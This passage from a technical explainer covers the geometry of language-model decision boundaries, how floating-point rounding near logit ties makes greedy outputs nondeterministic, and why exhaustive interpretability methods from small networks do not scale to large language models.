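An exact geometric description is possible inside the network. Just before choosing a token, a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. The logit of token j is wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where wⱼ and bⱼ are that token's weights and bias. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give each token a centre and a weight,

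cⱼ = wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖²/4.

The model's top choice is the token for which ‖h − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ is smallest. Multiplying out the square gives ‖h‖² − (wⱼ·h + bⱼ). The first term is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest value. This divides the space of h into convex cells with flat sides, at most one per token.

The cells are exact, but they are only the regions of the last layer, like the convex regions in an image classifier's feature space. It is harder to find out which prompts end up in which cell. Ma and Wolfinger extend the geometry to earlier layers by treating the network as piecewise linear. Their proof covers single-token prompts and neurons such as ReLU, and leaves out the normalisation steps that most language models use.

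When a prompt has several tokens, attention uses a smooth non-linear function called softmax to set how much information it takes from each one. Many current models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Ma and Wolfinger approximate these functions with ReLU networks and treat the information from other tokens as a jump between regions. Their method can be used to interpret hidden states, but it doesn't give exact decision regions over prompts.

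### Rounding errors near a tie

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so calculations involve small rounding errors. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (April 2026), Islam, Villarreal and colleagues examined how these errors affect a decision boundary. They took Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered it until the model's top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then moved this representation by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token had the highest logit at each of about 40,000 points.

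The pictures of the three planes tested looked like static. In each plane, 15–16% of neighbouring pairs of points had different top-scoring outputs, and there were between 779 and 866 separate regions. A single straight boundary across such a grid would separate at most about 0.5% of neighbouring pairs.

The steps were too small for the computer to represent accurately. With 32-bit precision, the numbers nearest to 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ away. A step of 10⁻¹⁰ spread over 4,096 coordinates changes a typical coordinate by about 10⁻¹², so most coordinates round back to the same value and a few jump to a neighbouring one. The picture therefore shows the behaviour of the program that runs the network, not the shape of the function that its weights define. Islam and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this. When they averaged 100 runs with tiny random changes, their estimate of the network's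 sensitivity fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615.

At a tie, even the smallest error can decide the answer. If rounding changes the difference between two logits by at most 0.0001, it can flip the answer only where that difference is already below 0.0001. On ordinary prompts, the average difference between the top two logits was between 0.54 and 0.98, depending on the model and dataset, and it barely shrank during similar tiny perturbations. Most steps did not change the network's final representation. The hundreds of fragments appeared very close to a tie that the researchers had constructed, so they cannot explain the islands in Zhao and colleagues' pictures, where neighbouring points differ by whole numbers.

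Near-ties occur naturally in long answers because the model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens. If each choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a near-tie that rounding flips, a one-token label would almost never change, but a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere. All later tokens could then differ too.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how often a model's answers to mathematics problems differed between computing setups when it always chose the most likely token. Over 90% of answers differed when the calculations used a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found different outputs for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.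 Whether a token changed depended mainly on the difference between the top two logits. Recalculating only the final layer at higher precision when that difference was small increased exact agreement by 12 to 36 percentage points.

### What the methods for small networks lose

The methods that worked on small networks depended on conditions that language models rarely meet.

| Method | What made it possible | What changes in a language model |
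|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | Casper's transformer had 12,769 possible inputs | A prompt of ten tokens has about 10⁵² possibilities |
| Drawing exact regions | ReLU neurons and two continuous inputs | Softmax attention, smooth neurons and inputs made of tokens |
| Comparing the network with its rule | Somebody had chosen the rule behind the labels | No single rule generated the training text |
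| Explaining the whole mechanism | The network had as few as ten parameters | The models have billions of parameters |

Restricting the inputs can make it possible again to test every one. Mayne and colleagues allowed 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and asked each model about all 1,920 combinations. They did the same for 1,600 descriptions of houses and 1,936 descriptions of patients, so they knew the models' complete boundaries within these limits.

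Researchers asked seven models how an input would have to change for their prediction to change. They could check these explanations against the models' own behaviour, without a rule for the correct answers. With no further instructions, the models usually suggested changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. The changes suggested by OpenAI's o3 worked every time, but on the patient data they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the possible range.

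When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable boundaries could not explain these failures, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 wordings of the question. This check covers only the inputs listed in the prompt, and also mentioning the person's occupation could change the boundary.

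Knowing the rule that generated the points is also of limited help in judging in-context learning. Zhao and colleagues knew the rule, but the model saw only the examples, which many boundaries fit, as with the four XOR points. An answer that disagrees with the intended boundary far from any example may still be a reasonable guess. The maps of the Earth have a true answer at every point, so one can identify errors, but a correct map still doesn't show how the model stores that information.

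Finding out how a language model classifies the points requires access to its weights. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not have Claude's weights, so they could describe its predictions but not its mechanism. Researchers who have a model's weights can use ablation or interchange interventions to test claims about parts of it. Explaining the whole model is much harder. Even ARC's 432-parameter network remains mostly unexplained, and Llama 3 8B has about 18 million times as many parameters.
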